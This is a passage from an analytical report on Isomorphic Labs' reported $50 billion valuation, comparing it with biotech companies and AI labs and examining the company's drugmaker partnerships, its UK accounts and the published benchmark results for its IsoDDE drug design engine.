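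| Company | Date | Value | Annualised revenue | Value divided by revenue | Products or most advanced trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| argenx | 1 December 2026 | About $62 billion | $6.9 billion | 9.0 | Vyvgart on sale; a second drug in phase 3 |
| argenx | 2 December 2026 | $71.8 billion | $6.9 billion | 10.4 | The same, after a successful phase 3 trial |
| Alnylam | Late October 2026 | $31.1 billion | $5.8 billion | 5.3 | Amvuttra, Givlaari and others on sale |
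| Alnylam | 13 November 2026 | About $22 billion | $5.8 billion | 3.8 | The same |
| Isomorphic Labs | November 2026 | About $50 billion (reported) | No drug sales | – | Preclinical |

The change at argenx came from a single trial of its drug empasiprubart in 154 people with a rare nerve disease that weakens the hands and arms. The trial compared the drug with antibody infusions, the only approved treatment. According to International Business Times' *Argenx Stock Soars to Record High* (2026), the drug was no worse than the infusions on the main measure, grip strength in the weaker hand, and did better on several secondary ones. The shares rose 15.6 per cent that morning, adding nearly $10 billion to the company's market value, about twice what Isomorphic raised in its round. Analysts at Citi said the results matched their most optimistic scenario, which they could prepare in advance because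 they already knew the drug, the disease and the treatment it would replace.

Alnylam's shares, by contrast, fell 26 per cent in the month to 13 November, according to the German share-price page AktienCheck's *Alnylam Pharmaceuticals Aktie*. Fidler (2026), in *Earnings roundup*, attributed the sell-off to fears about one of the company's top drugs. Yet third-quarter product revenue rose 52 per cent from a year earlier to $1.29 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Alnylam Reports $2.17 Billion in Q3 Net Income, Including Tax Benefit* (2026).

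24/7 Wall St.'s *Alnylam Pharmaceuticals (ALNY) Stock Price, News & Analysis* gives a 52-week high of $480 a share. At the current number of shares, that would value Alnylam at about $64 billion, more than Isomorphic's reported valuation. By mid-November the price had fallen by about two thirds, to $164. Analysts' average price target in late October was still $368, so they had not foreseen all of the fall. If analysts can be this far from the market on a company with approved drugs and published accounts, the range of reasonable values for Isomorphic must be very wide.

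The ratios also depend on which period's revenue is used. Alnylam's November ratio rises from 3.8 to 4.6 when calculated with its revenue over the previous twelve months, $4.8 billion. Even at argenx's higher ratio, a company would need sales of about $4.8 billion a year to be worth $50 billion.

A company's value includes the cash it holds. At the end of September argenx had $3.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, about 5 per cent of its market value in December. Isomorphic has raised $7.7 billion, including $5 billion in this round. If the reported $50 billion is post-money, investors valued its technology and programmes at roughly $42 billion to $45 billion, depending on how much of the earlier money it has spent.

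### Other AI drug companies

Isomorphic's reported valuation is also far above those of companies in the same business. Recursion, Schrödinger and Insilico Medicine, three of the best-known listed companies that use software to find or design drugs, were each worth less than $5 billion at the start of 2026. In 2024, Recursion had revenue of about $59 million, Schrödinger about $208 million and Insilico about $86 million. All three have taken drugs of their own into human trials. Each company's shares would have had to rise at least tenfold during 2026 to match Isomorphic's valuation.

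Stock-market investors have already marked down AI drug-design companies. Exscientia, a British pioneer in the field, went public in 2021 at a value of well over $2 billion. Three years later, Recursion agreed to buy it for $688 million in shares. Isomorphic is not yet publicly traded, so the stock market does not reprice it daily.

The gap is just as wide among private companies. Investors valued Chai Discovery, which designs antibodies with AI, at $1.3 billion in December 2025, and Lila Sciences, which combines AI with automated laboratories, at a similar amount in October 2025. Isomorphic's reported valuation is nearly 40 times either figure. Those two valuations are about a year old, and investors have put a lot of money into the field since, so the gap may now be smaller.

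Investors have reasons to pay more for Isomorphic. Hassabis leads it, its technology builds on AlphaFold, Alphabet backs it, and it has contracts with several of the largest drugmakers. It also has far more cash than its rivals, so it can run more programmes at once and is less likely to have to sell shares at a bad time. These advantages improve its chances of producing drugs but do not shorten the trials, and several of the cheaper companies are further along in theirs.

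### The largest biotech financings

Isomorphic has now raised two of the three largest private rounds in biotech. Analysts told BioSpace, a trade news site, that its $2.1 billion round in May was "the second largest biotech round of all time", behind only the launch financing of Altos Labs.

| Company | Date | Amount | Type of financing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic Labs | November 2026 | $5 billion | Private round |
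| Altos Labs | 2022 | $3 billion | Private launch financing |
| Isomorphic Labs | May 2026 | $2.1 billion | Private round |
| Xaira Therapeutics | 2024 | $1 billion | Private launch financing |
| Kailera Therapeutics | April 2026 | $718 million | Stock-market listing |
| Boltz | 2026 | $110 million | Private funding |

Of these companies, Xaira has the plans most like Isomorphic's, since it also builds AI models and develops its own drugs. The consultancy Galen Growth compared Xaira's launch financing with Isomorphic's May round. Boltz makes AI models that predict how molecules fit together. Its $110 million is a more typical sum for a young company in the field, and *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* (Dogum, 2026) lists it among the year's main events.

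A biotech company usually raises its largest single sum when it lists on the stock market. EY describes Kailera's listing as the biggest in the sector's history, ahead of Moderna's in 2018. Isomorphic's Series C raised seven times as much as Kailera's listing. The trade publication Capsul News counted $8.89 billion raised by all biotech listings in 2026 up to early November, an average of $307 million each. Isomorphic's round came to more than half of that total.

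Isomorphic also accounts for much of the private money raised in a record year for drug-discovery start-ups. The sector has raised $23.2 billion in 2026, according to *Isomorphic Labs Raised $5 Billion in a Series C* (2026), an article on the investment site HedgeCo that cites Quartz. Isomorphic's two rounds this year add up to $7.1 billion, which is 31 per cent of the total if that figure already includes the November round, and 25 per cent if the round has to be added to it.

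The size of a round is weak evidence about valuation, since a company can raise a large sum by selling a large share of itself. It does narrow down the possible investors, because few specialist biotech funds can invest on this scale, while the firms that finance AI laboratories do so regularly.

### AI companies

AI companies have sold shares at much higher multiples of revenue than drugmakers trade at, and some had no revenue when they did so. The table gives valuations from funding rounds between April 2025 and March 2026, with each company's revenue at the time. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from the companies' funding announcements, and those for Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, both founded by former OpenAI executives, come from press reports.

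| Company | Date of price | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation divided by revenue | Products at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2026 | $852 billion | About $24 billion | 36 | ChatGPT and others |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 | Claude |
| Safe Superintelligence | April 2025 | $32 billion | None | – | None |
| Thinking Machines Lab | July 2025 | $12 billion | None | – | None |
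| Isomorphic Labs | November 2026 | About $50 billion (reported) | No drug sales | – | None |

These valuations all predate Isomorphic's, and revenue at the two largest companies has grown quickly since, so the ratios apply only to those rounds. At 27 to 36 times revenue, a $50 billion valuation would correspond to annual revenue of $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion. Lilly and Novartis paid $82.5 million upfront, which is far less than that.

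Safe Superintelligence is the nearest precedent. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 to build a safe AI system more capable than people, and planned to sell nothing until it had built one. In September 2024 it raised $1 billion at a valuation that Reuters' sources put at $5 billion. Seven months later the Financial Times reported a valuation of $32 billion. The company had published no results in those seven months that could explain the sixfold rise.

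The investors overlap as well. Greenoaks led the round at $32 billion, and Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz had both invested at $5 billion. All three new investors that Isomorphic named in November had already backed an AI company with no product at a valuation in the billions. Andreessen Horowitz also led the Thinking Machines round. A $50 billion valuation for Isomorphic would be consistent with these firms' history of paying for a team and a research plan.

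Such valuations depend heavily on key individuals. Safe Superintelligence's chief executive, Daniel Gross, left for Meta less than three months after its $32 billion valuation was reported. Isomorphic similarly depends on Hassabis, although it has a larger staff and drug programmes that would remain if he left.

### Why investors price the two groups differently

Investors value most drug companies one drug at a time. They estimate how many patients might take each drug, at what price, and for how many years before patents expire and cheaper copies arrive. They then reduce the result to allow for the chance of failure and the wait. A trial result changes a drug's chance of success, so the share price can move within minutes, as it did at argenx. This method also limits how high the share price can go, because the number of patients caps the market for a rare-disease drug, and sales of even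 the best-selling drug collapse at some point after its patents end.

AI companies have no such list of separate products to add up. Their investors look mostly at how fast revenue is growing and what future models might do. Anthropic reported in February that its annualised revenue had grown more than tenfold in each of the previous three years. A high multiple falls quickly even for a company growing a third as fast. If an investor pays 27 times revenue and revenue triples within a year, the same price is only nine times revenue, the level at which argenx traded before its trial result.

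AI companies can grow this fast because they can sell a better model as soon as they finish it. A drugmaker has to test a better molecule for years before anyone can buy it. But a dollar of AI revenue may be worth less than a dollar of drug revenue. Running the models takes a lot of computing power, while most drugs are cheap to make once approved. Customers can also switch to a rival's model within days, whereas a patent keeps direct copies of a drug off the market for years. AI multiples are therefore reasonable only if growth continues for some time.

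Biotech and AI companies also face different risks. A failed trial usually hurts only one drugmaker, but AI companies depend on many of the same things, including chips, data centres and investors willing to pay for both, so bad news about any of these tends to lower valuations across the group.

### Which group Isomorphic belongs with

For the past two years, biotech investors have been moving away from companies like Isomorphic. Ben Zercher, an analyst at PitchBook, which tracks private investment, told BioSpace in May that they had pushed AI drug developers "away from platform promises and toward clinical specificity", meaning that they wanted to see particular drugs in trials. Isomorphic had not disclosed any molecules. Zercher thought it was operating entirely outside this trend because of Alphabet's support and what he called the "DeepMind halo". He said it was "probably a healthy split"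 for rounds like Isomorphic's to let technology investors put money into biotech while other companies concentrate on bringing drugs to patients.

Zercher was commenting on the May round, but the November one fits his description even better. Eluri reports that biopharma investors now say they no longer fund companies just for being labelled AI, and that money is moving towards companies with drugs in trials. That caution was not obvious from the largest deals, since by September companies that use AI had raised five of the year's ten largest biopharma venture rounds. The HedgeCo article says growth investors are betting that computer-aided design can get molecules to trials faster and at lower cost.

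The lead investors' explanations also sound like arguments for investing in an AI company. In Isomorphic Labs' statement announcing the round, Neil Mehta of Greenoaks praised models that predict complex biological behaviour and "systematically map the path to new medicines". Konstantine Buhler of Sequoia called the company's work "foundational technology for the future of medicine" and mentioned a growing portfolio of drug candidates. Neither named a drug or disease or gave a sales forecast. Investors rarely do so in a press release, and these investors may have studied individual programmes in private, so their statements are weak evidence of how they reached a price.

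Galen Growth said the May round signalled that investors now believe AI can industrialise drug discovery. Hassabis has the same aim and wants a platform for hundreds of drugs a year. That prospect is probably the best argument for valuing Isomorphic like an AI company. If the same models can design drugs for many diseases, improving those models would raise the value of every current and future programme at once. Valuing its current drugs one by one would miss most of that gain.

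Dogum, who edits the trade publication Drug Discovery Online, is more sceptical. He hopes that AI will produce better drugs faster but is "highly doubtful" that it will cure most diseases within ten years, because too much about biology remains unknown. Better models alone would not remove that obstacle, because a well-designed molecule still fails if its target does not drive the disease. He also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI entered biotech during 2026. If general AI companies can do part of the same work, Isomorphic's technology will be less scarce than when the company released AlphaFold 3.

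Isomorphic differs most from AI companies in how soon it can earn revenue. Thinking Machines released its first product, a service for customising AI models, less than three months after investors valued it at $12 billion. Isomorphic could earn money before its drugs reach the market by charging drugmakers to use its models, but Schrödinger's revenue suggests that this market is small. Schrödinger has sold drug-design software for more than 30 years, and its total revenue in 2024 was about $208 million. Even at OpenAI's multiple of 36 times revenue, that would support a valuation of only about $7.5 billion, and the rest of the $50 billion would have to come from drugs.

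We think the comparison with AI laboratories explains how investors could have arrived at $50 billion. It is weaker evidence that Isomorphic is worth that much, because the company will earn most of its money as argenx and Alnylam do, from drugs approved after long trials. None of the investors it named backs only biotech companies, although GV and Andreessen Horowitz both have experienced life-science teams. A large investment from a specialist biotech fund would be better evidence of Isomorphic's value, since such funds are used to estimating what each drug might earn.

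### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

The round closed during a sharp fall in the share prices of listed AI companies. The Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5 per cent on 5 November, the day after Bloomberg reported the $50 billion figure. The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026) that the drop left the index at 24,315, about 12 per cent below its October record. Chipmakers' shares fell further, with the PHLX index that tracks them losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026).

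Reuters attributed the fall in tech stocks to worries about how AI companies were financing themselves and whether their spending would pay off (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, 2026). Investors also feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. Voters had opposed data centres in nearly every local ballot on them that week. Then Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in a scandal. Jensen (2026) wrote in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* that the elections and Huang's downfall had triggered a "reckoning" for the industry, but that Isomorphic's investors appeared unfazed.

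Hassabis had to answer questions about Nvidia's troubles on the day of the announcement. He told Bloomberg that Isomorphic had "very secure compute pipelines", according to *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks* (Dina, 2026). Worries about data centres probably matter less to Isomorphic than to companies that build them or borrow heavily to rent them, because its main costs will increasingly be laboratories and trials.

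The timing makes comparisons with listed companies difficult. Bloomberg's sources first gave a range of $40 billion to $50 billion on 8 October, the same month the Nasdaq set its record. By 4 November they were giving $50 billion, although AI shares had already begun to fall. If investors had reduced that valuation in line with the Nasdaq's 12 per cent fall, it would have been about $44 billion, or about $37.5 billion if they had matched the fall in chip shares. Nobody outside the deal knows whether they adjusted the final price this way, because the only reported valuation dates from before the worst day of the fall.

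The price could have stayed the same because investors saw Isomorphic as largely separate from the rest of the AI industry, or because they had settled the main terms in October and did not want to reopen them. Private investors often stick to agreed terms through a few bad weeks, partly because pulling out harms their reputation with other founders. The excess demand that Isomorphic reported fits the first explanation slightly better, but investors may have made those offers before the fall.

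On the day of the announcement, pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026) called the round a sign of investors' "insatiable appetite" for AI companies. That is hard to reconcile with the stock market at the time, where far more people were buying and selling. A small group of investors agreeing on one company is weak evidence about demand for other AI companies.

*This week in charts* (Wu, 2026) described a pullback in biotech shares too, in early October, alongside a rapid pace of start-up buyouts. Shares in the large biotech companies then moved in different directions on company news. Alnylam fell by a quarter in the month to mid-November, while argenx reached a record on 2 December. The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December and closed at 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...* (2026).

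Isomorphic's price therefore looks less favourable compared with AI companies in early December than it did in early October. Over the same two months, it came to look lower compared with argenx and higher compared with Alnylam. Isomorphic had published no trial result or new contract terms in that time that would justify a change in either direction.

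## Revenue so far: partnership contracts and company accounts

Isomorphic's only known income comes from contracts with drugmakers. Two of its four partners, Lilly and Novartis, agreed to pay a combined $82.5 million upfront and could owe another $2.9 billion in milestone payments if the drugs succeed. The amounts in the other two contracts, with Johnson & Johnson and MSD, are undisclosed. The known upfront money equals about 0.2 per cent of the reported $50 billion valuation, and the full $2.9 billion would equal about 6 per cent.

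### The four partnerships

The terms in the table come from Isomorphic's releases, except for the financial terms of the MSD contract, which come from Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026), a Dow Jones report. MSD is Merck's name outside the United States and Canada.

| Partner | Announced | Scope | Guaranteed money | Conditional money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
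| Eli Lilly | 7 January 2024 | Several targets, small molecules | $45 million | Up to $1.7 billion in milestones; royalties up to the low double digits |
| Novartis | 7 January 2024 | Three targets, small molecules | $37.5 million and some research costs | Up to $1.2 billion in milestones; royalties from the mid-single to the low double digits |
| Novartis (expansion) | 18 February 2025 | Up to three more programmes | No figure given | "Same financial terms" as the first contract |
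| Johnson & Johnson | 20 January 2026 | Several targets, several types of drug | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| MSD | 19 November 2026 | One cancer target, small molecules | Upfront payment of undisclosed size | Milestones and royalties of undisclosed size |

The subtitle of the Lilly release gives the deal's total value as $1.7 billion, but Isomorphic Labs says in the text that the milestones alone could reach that sum. The two figures differ only by the $45 million upfront payment. Isomorphic Labs (2024) said the Lilly and Novartis contracts could together be worth nearly $3 billion, before royalties. Two years later, pharmaphorum's *J&J bets on Isomorphic for AI-powered drug hunt* described the same sum as money the two companies had "pledged", which is misleading because about 97 per cent of it depends on results.

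The value of the Novartis expansion is unclear. Isomorphic Labs (2025) announced up to three more programmes on the original terms, without disclosing a new upfront payment. If those terms include the upfront payment, each extra programme would bring $12.5 million on signing and up to $400 million in milestones. Three extra programmes would raise the guaranteed total from Lilly and Novartis to $120 million and the conditional total to $4.1 billion.

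Dubach's sceptical blog post *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds* puts the partnerships' potential value above $4 billion and the ratio of promised to paid money at 50 to 1. Those numbers fit if the Novartis expansion added $1.2 billion in milestones and nothing upfront. The original contracts give a ratio of 35 to 1, which would stay about the same if Novartis also paid upfront for the new programmes.

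The Johnson & Johnson contract covers more kinds of drug than the first two. Besides small molecules, it includes antibodies, peptides (short chains of amino acids) and molecular glues, which make two proteins stick together. According to Isomorphic Labs (2026), the company will do the predictions and design by computer, while Johnson & Johnson will run the laboratory experiments and take the programmes forward. The release gives no financial terms, so it is unclear whether Johnson & Johnson paid anything upfront.

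MSD is paying an upfront sum. It will also supply data for IsoDDE to run on and take responsibility for preclinical and clinical development, manufacturing and sales. Morningstar reports that Isomorphic can choose to pay part of the development costs in return for higher royalties, an option not mentioned in the releases on the three earlier partnerships. Isomorphic could use some of its new $5 billion to get a larger share of a promising drug's sales, but it would lose that money if the drug failed.

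The missing figures could be much larger than the known ones, but we doubt it. If a drugmaker were paying an unusually large sum for access to the engine, Isomorphic would have good reason to publicise it, especially in the same week as a funding round. Still, MSD could pay several times what Lilly did without its shareholders noticing. Robinson (2026) reports in *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery* that MSD's cancer drug Keytruda brought in about $25 billion in the first nine months of 2026. That is more than $90 million a day, which exceeds Lilly's and Novartis's upfront payments combined.

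### How much of the conditional money might arrive

Isomorphic has not disclosed whether it has earned any milestone payments. Its announcement of the November round does not mention any, and neither does *Ambitious challenges demand pioneering collaborations*, the company's summary of its partnerships. In May, Jaderberg said the engine was "hitting key milestones", but he was referring to internal programmes, which have no partner to make milestone payments. Lilly and Novartis may have paid some early milestones without announcing them, since these tend to be small.

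Success rates give a rough idea of how much Isomorphic might eventually receive, but a record of actual payments would be better evidence. Sertkaya and colleagues' cost estimates imply that developers start preclinical tests on about twelve candidates for every drug that reaches the market. If each programme had a one-in-twelve chance of approval, with the whole $2.9 billion due at that point, the expected payment would be about $240 million. Most of it would arrive at least ten years after the companies signed. At the 11 per cent annual discount rate that Sertkaya and colleagues use, $240 million in ten years is worth about $85 million today, roughly the same as the upfront payments.

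The true figure could be higher, because contracts usually also include payments for earlier stages, which more programmes reach. It could also be lower, because some programmes will never produce a molecule to test and some approved drugs will miss their sales targets.

Isomorphic's investors presumably expect its drugs to succeed more often than average. If one programme in four reached the market, three times the rate assumed above, the milestones would be worth about $255 million today with the other assumptions unchanged, still only half a per cent of $50 billion. Royalties would arrive later but could be worth much more. A 10 per cent royalty on a drug with sales of $3 billion a year would bring in $300 million annually, more than the expected total from all the milestones at average success rates.

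### The company's accounts

Isomorphic Labs Limited, the group's British company, files annual accounts. Sifted's *DeepMind AI drug discovery spinout Isomorphic Labs quadruples R&D spend* reports the main figures for 2022 and 2023. Endole's *Isomorphic Labs Limited*, a page on a company-data site, gives the balance sheet for the end of 2024 and the changes from a year earlier. The table combines the two sources, with a dash where neither gives a figure.

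| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover | – | None | – |
| Research and development | £12 million | £49 million | – |
| Staff costs | £7 million | £20 million | – |
| Loss after tax | £17 million | £60 million | – |
| Employees | 43 | 71 | 125 |
| Cash at year end | – | £24.9 million | £26.0 million |
| Total assets | – | £71.5 million | £213.4 million |
| Net assets | – | £12.1 million | £122.6 million |

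Isomorphic signed with Lilly and Novartis in the last quarter of 2023, and companies generally record an upfront payment as revenue gradually, as they do the work, so the lack of turnover that year does not mean that the contracts were worthless. Sifted did find $583,000 of operating income from the two partnerships, less than 1 per cent of the upfront total. Most of the rest should appear in the accounts for 2024 and later years. Endole marks the turnover for 2024 as "unreported", a word it also uses for the company's telephone number, so it means that the site has no figure, not that the company reported zero.

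Spending was growing much faster than income. The company lost an estimated £2.4 million in 2021, according to the *Isomorphic Labs* page on startups.one.gob.es, a start-up database on a Spanish government site, and £60 million in 2023. Research spending quadrupled in 2023. Staff cost £20 million in total that year, so at least £29 million of the research budget went on other things, probably computing and outside laboratories. The upfront payments from Lilly and Novartis were worth about £65 million at the time, so they would have covered the 2023 loss with about £5 million left over.

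Alphabet, the only owner until the Series A in March 2025, paid for nearly everything else. The balance sheet shows roughly how much it put in, because a company's net assets rise when its owners add capital and fall when it makes a loss. By the end of 2023 Isomorphic had lost about £79 million in total and still had net assets of £12 million, so it must have received about £91 million in capital.

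Its net assets rose by a further £110 million in 2024. If it made a loss that year, the new capital exceeded £110 million, and if the loss matched 2023's, the new capital was about £170 million. Endole's filing list includes a share issue in September 2024, which is consistent with new capital. These estimates may slightly overstate the cash from Alphabet, because accounts can also count share awards to staff as capital.

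Alphabet can easily afford such sums. Dubach notes that Other Bets, which contains Alphabet's young businesses, made an operating loss of $3.6 billion in 2025, while Alphabet as a whole earned $132 billion in net income. Isomorphic lost only about $75 million in 2023. Unlike most biotech start-ups, it has therefore never needed income from partners to survive.

The £26 million in cash at the end of 2024 is a poor guide to how long the company could have operated. It also had £187 million in other assets, which may include cash lent to its parent, a common practice among subsidiaries of large groups. The British accounts may also leave out part of the business, because other companies in the group may employ the staff in Switzerland and the United States. That could explain part of the increase from 125 employees at the end of 2024 to more than 300 about a year later.

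These figures all predate the first outside investment, so they do not reflect current spending. At its 2023 loss per employee, Isomorphic would lose about £250 million a year with a staff of 300. The $7.7 billion it has raised would last more than 20 years at that rate. Investors must therefore expect spending to rise several times over, with much of the increase going to computing and human trials.

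The accounts for 2025, which were due at Companies House by 30 September 2026, would be a better guide. They should include revenue from the Lilly and Novartis contracts and the first year of spending after the Series A. They may also help show who owns the British company, which issued shares on 31 March 2025, the day Isomorphic announced that round. The spring 2026 summary lists no owner, but widely spread shares are a less likely explanation because Endole still listed Alphabet as the company's controller around the end of 2025.

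### What the contracts suggest about the engine

When it announced its May round, Isomorphic Labs (2026) called the partnerships "a significant validation" of its approach. The best evidence for this is Novartis's decision to expand its partnership 13 months after the first contract, when it had seen a year of confidential results. Marshall, Novartis's head of biomedical research, said that the company had deliberately started with particularly challenging targets and that the work had explored "new chemical spaces" that traditional methods could not reach. Her statement appeared in Isomorphic's press release, where partners are rarely critical, but Novartis also added more programmes. Even Dubach considers the expansion a positive signal.

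The later contracts add some support, because Johnson & Johnson and MSD both have large research departments and could have chosen other AI companies. Johnson & Johnson also wanted help with types of drug beyond the small molecules that Isomorphic started with in its first two contracts.

However, drugmakers may have good reason to sign such contracts even when they have serious doubts. Suppose a new drug for a difficult target would be worth $1 billion to Novartis. Ignoring later payments, paying $12.5 million upfront would be worthwhile if working with Isomorphic raised the chance of finding that drug by just over one percentage point. Dubach argues that drugmakers lose almost nothing under these contracts if the drugs fail, and that the small upfront share is normal for AI drug-discovery deals. If so, the terms give little reason to think that drugmakers rate Isomorphic far above its rivals,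 although its reported valuation is many times theirs.

Besides Isomorphic, Lilly works with Chai Discovery on large-molecule drugs. Isomorphic's partnership page, updated in November 2026, mentions no expansion of the Lilly contract, which the companies announced almost three years earlier. Novartis expanded its contract after seeing a year of results, but on the same terms, so it apparently did not pay more per programme, possibly because the first contract had already fixed the price of any additional programmes.

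The upfront payments understate what the partners contribute. MSD is giving Isomorphic access to some of its private data, and Johnson & Johnson is running the experiments. Taking one of the resulting drugs through trials and regulatory review would cost MSD about $130 million in cash, based on Sertkaya and colleagues' average costs. But MSD would commit that money in stages and could presumably stop after a poor result.

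Isomorphic may also have preferred small upfront payments. Start-ups short of cash often have to accept lower royalties in exchange for more money on signing. Isomorphic, backed by Alphabet, could afford to take less on signing in exchange for higher royalties, and its option to share costs with MSD suggests that it wants a larger stake in successful drugs. The disclosed royalties only weakly support this explanation, since they start in the mid-single digits at Novartis and go no higher than the low double digits at either company.

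We think the contracts show that four large drugmakers consider the engine worth trying, and that one found it worth continuing with. This is useful evidence that the technology has some value, but the drugmakers have risked too little money for the contracts to support a $50 billion valuation.

On its partnership page, Isomorphic Labs says it measures partnerships by how far they move potential medicines towards the clinic. The only public evidence of this so far is in the November announcement, where the company reported positive preclinical results "with partners" but did not name the partners or the drugs. If a partner began a human trial of a molecule that IsoDDE designed, that would be much stronger evidence than another contract, because the partner would be spending its own money on a specific drug after seeing the laboratory data.

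## Benchmarks and laboratory evidence for the drug design engine

Isomorphic has published one detailed account of what IsoDDE can do, a 27-page technical report from 10 February 2026. The company reports that IsoDDE predicts how molecules fit unfamiliar proteins far better than AlphaFold 3 does, and estimates binding strength somewhat better than a leading physics-based method. Outsiders cannot check these results, because Isomorphic has released neither the engine nor a full description of it. There is much less public evidence about the company's drugs. It has not named a molecule or a target, and it no longer gives a date for its first human trial.

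### What the engine predicts

A small-molecule drug usually sits in a pocket, a hollow on the surface of a protein. IsoDDE predicts where the molecule sits and what shape the protein takes around it. A chemist with that picture knows which parts of the molecule touch the protein and which point into empty space, and can add or remove atoms accordingly. Researchers traditionally get this picture by growing crystals of the protein with the molecule attached and examining them with X-rays, which can take months and sometimes fails.

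The engine also estimates binding affinity, which is how tightly the molecule binds to its target. Chemists can think of far more variants of a molecule than they can afford to make, and MoveTheNeedle.news describes affinity estimates as a better way to choose which variants to put through costly laboratory tests.

Both predictions depend on knowing where the pocket is. Some pockets, called "cryptic" pockets, open only when a molecule binds, so they do not show up in images of the protein alone. IsoDDE predicts likely binding sites using only the protein's amino acid sequence. Finding a hidden pocket can turn a protein that drugmakers had given up on into a possible target, or offer a second way to act on a familiar one.

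Antibodies need a different kind of prediction because they attach to their targets through several loops. One loop, CDR-H3, varies most between antibodies, which makes it the hardest to model. A company that can predict its shape can design antibodies on a computer with less trial and error in the laboratory.

### The scores

The table gives the main results of Isomorphic Labs' *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026), as summarised in the trade article *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*. These scores are from February. *OriDynamics* (2026), a paper on modelling how proteins move, cites a second version of the report, which Isomorphic has posted since then.

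| Task | Test | IsoDDE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of a small molecule | Runs N' Poses, least familiar cases | 50% correct | AlphaFold 3: 23.3% |
| Position of a small molecule | FoldBench | 76.0% correct | AlphaFold 3: 64.9% |
| Position of an antibody | FoldBench | 75.6% correct | AlphaFold 3: 47.9% |
| Position of an antibody | 334 new antibody-target pairs | 39% highly accurate | AlphaFold 3: 17%; Boltz-2: 2% |
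| Shape of the CDR-H3 loop | The same 334 pairs | 70% accurate | AlphaFold 3: 58%; Boltz-2: 43% |
| Binding strength | FEP+ 4 | Correlation of 0.85 | FEP+: 0.78 |
| Binding strength | OpenFE | Correlation of 0.73 | FEP+: 0.72 |
| Binding strength | CASP16 | 0.75 | Next best method: 0.65 |
| Finding binding sites | Proteins newer than the training data | 0.75 | P2Rank: 0.51 |
| Finding hidden sites | The hidden sites in that set | 0.17 | P2Rank: 0.10 |

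The first result drew the most attention. AI models often do well on proteins and molecules that resemble their training examples and badly on others. Academic researchers built Runs N' Poses to measure this by sorting test cases by their similarity to older public structures. IsoDDE was right in half of the least similar cases, more than twice as often as AlphaFold 3. One of its successes was a molecule bound to a cryptic pocket where two copies of the immune receptor NKG2D meet, a case that Isomorphic Labs says AlphaFold 3 gets wrong.

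The advantage is much smaller on FoldBench, which was not built around unfamiliar cases in the same way. IsoDDE placed 76 per cent of small molecules correctly on that benchmark, against 65 per cent for AlphaFold 3. The engine should therefore help most with new kinds of target, even though half of its predictions for unfamiliar cases were wrong. Drugmakers have the least data on these targets and would probably pay the most for help with them.

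For antibodies, the score depends on how much computing the company pays for. When Isomorphic ran the model from 1,000 random starting points for each pair, the share of highly accurate predictions rose from 39 to 59 per cent, and the model got the CDR-H3 loop right in 84 per cent of cases. A company with $5 billion to spend can afford to do this routinely for its most important programmes.

Isomorphic competes with an established commercial product, Schrödinger's FEP+, in predicting binding strength. FEP+ uses free-energy perturbation, which simulates the atoms while one molecule gradually turns into another and calculates the difference in how tightly the two bind. The simulations are slow and require a carefully prepared crystal structure. IsoDDE needs no such structure, and Isomorphic says it takes a fraction of the time and cost.

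A correlation of 1 would mean that the predicted strengths rise and fall exactly in line with the measured ones. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 0.85 corresponds to about 72 per cent and FEP+'s 0.78 to about 61 per cent. On the OpenFE test the two methods are about equally accurate. That would still be valuable if the new method needs much less computing, because chemists could use it on many thousands of molecules instead of a short list. The CASP16 result needs more caution because the other entrants made their predictions blind in 2024, before the organisers released the measurements, whereas Isomorphic published its score more than a year afterwards.

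The results for hidden pockets are weaker than the company's announcement implies. The score in the last two rows of the table measures how well a method ranks the amino acids in a binding site above the others, and a perfect score is 1. IsoDDE scored 0.17, which means very roughly that one in six of the amino acids it picks out belongs to the site. This is better than P2Rank, a widely used open program, but a chemist would have to check many false leads.

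Isomorphic's best example of a hidden site is on cereblon, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction. Thalidomide and its relatives treat some blood cancers by binding to cereblon and changing which proteins it marks. *Identification of an allosteric site on the E3 ligase adapter cereblon*, published in Nature on 21 January 2026, reported a second, cryptic site. The molecule SB-405483 binds there, strengthens the binding of thalidomide-like drugs at the usual site and changes which proteins the cell destroys.

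IsoDDE identified both sites from cereblon's sequence alone. It then placed lenalidomide, a thalidomide relative, within 0.12 ångströms of its measured position, and SB-405483 within 0.33. Both errors are less than a quarter of the length of a bond between two carbon atoms, which is about 1.5 ångströms. The lenalidomide result shows little about how IsoDDE performs on unfamiliar cases, because structures of that drug on cereblon have been public since 2014. The SB-405483 result is more impressive, but Isomorphic ran the test after the experimenters had found the site, and chose which example to publish.

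### Undisclosed methods and data

Several independent scientists found the results impressive. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who is building open versions of AlphaFold, called IsoDDE "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4" in *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, a Nature news story reprinted in Scientific American. He was most struck by its performance on unfamiliar cases, which suggested to him that the company had done something new. He added that "we know nothing of the details".

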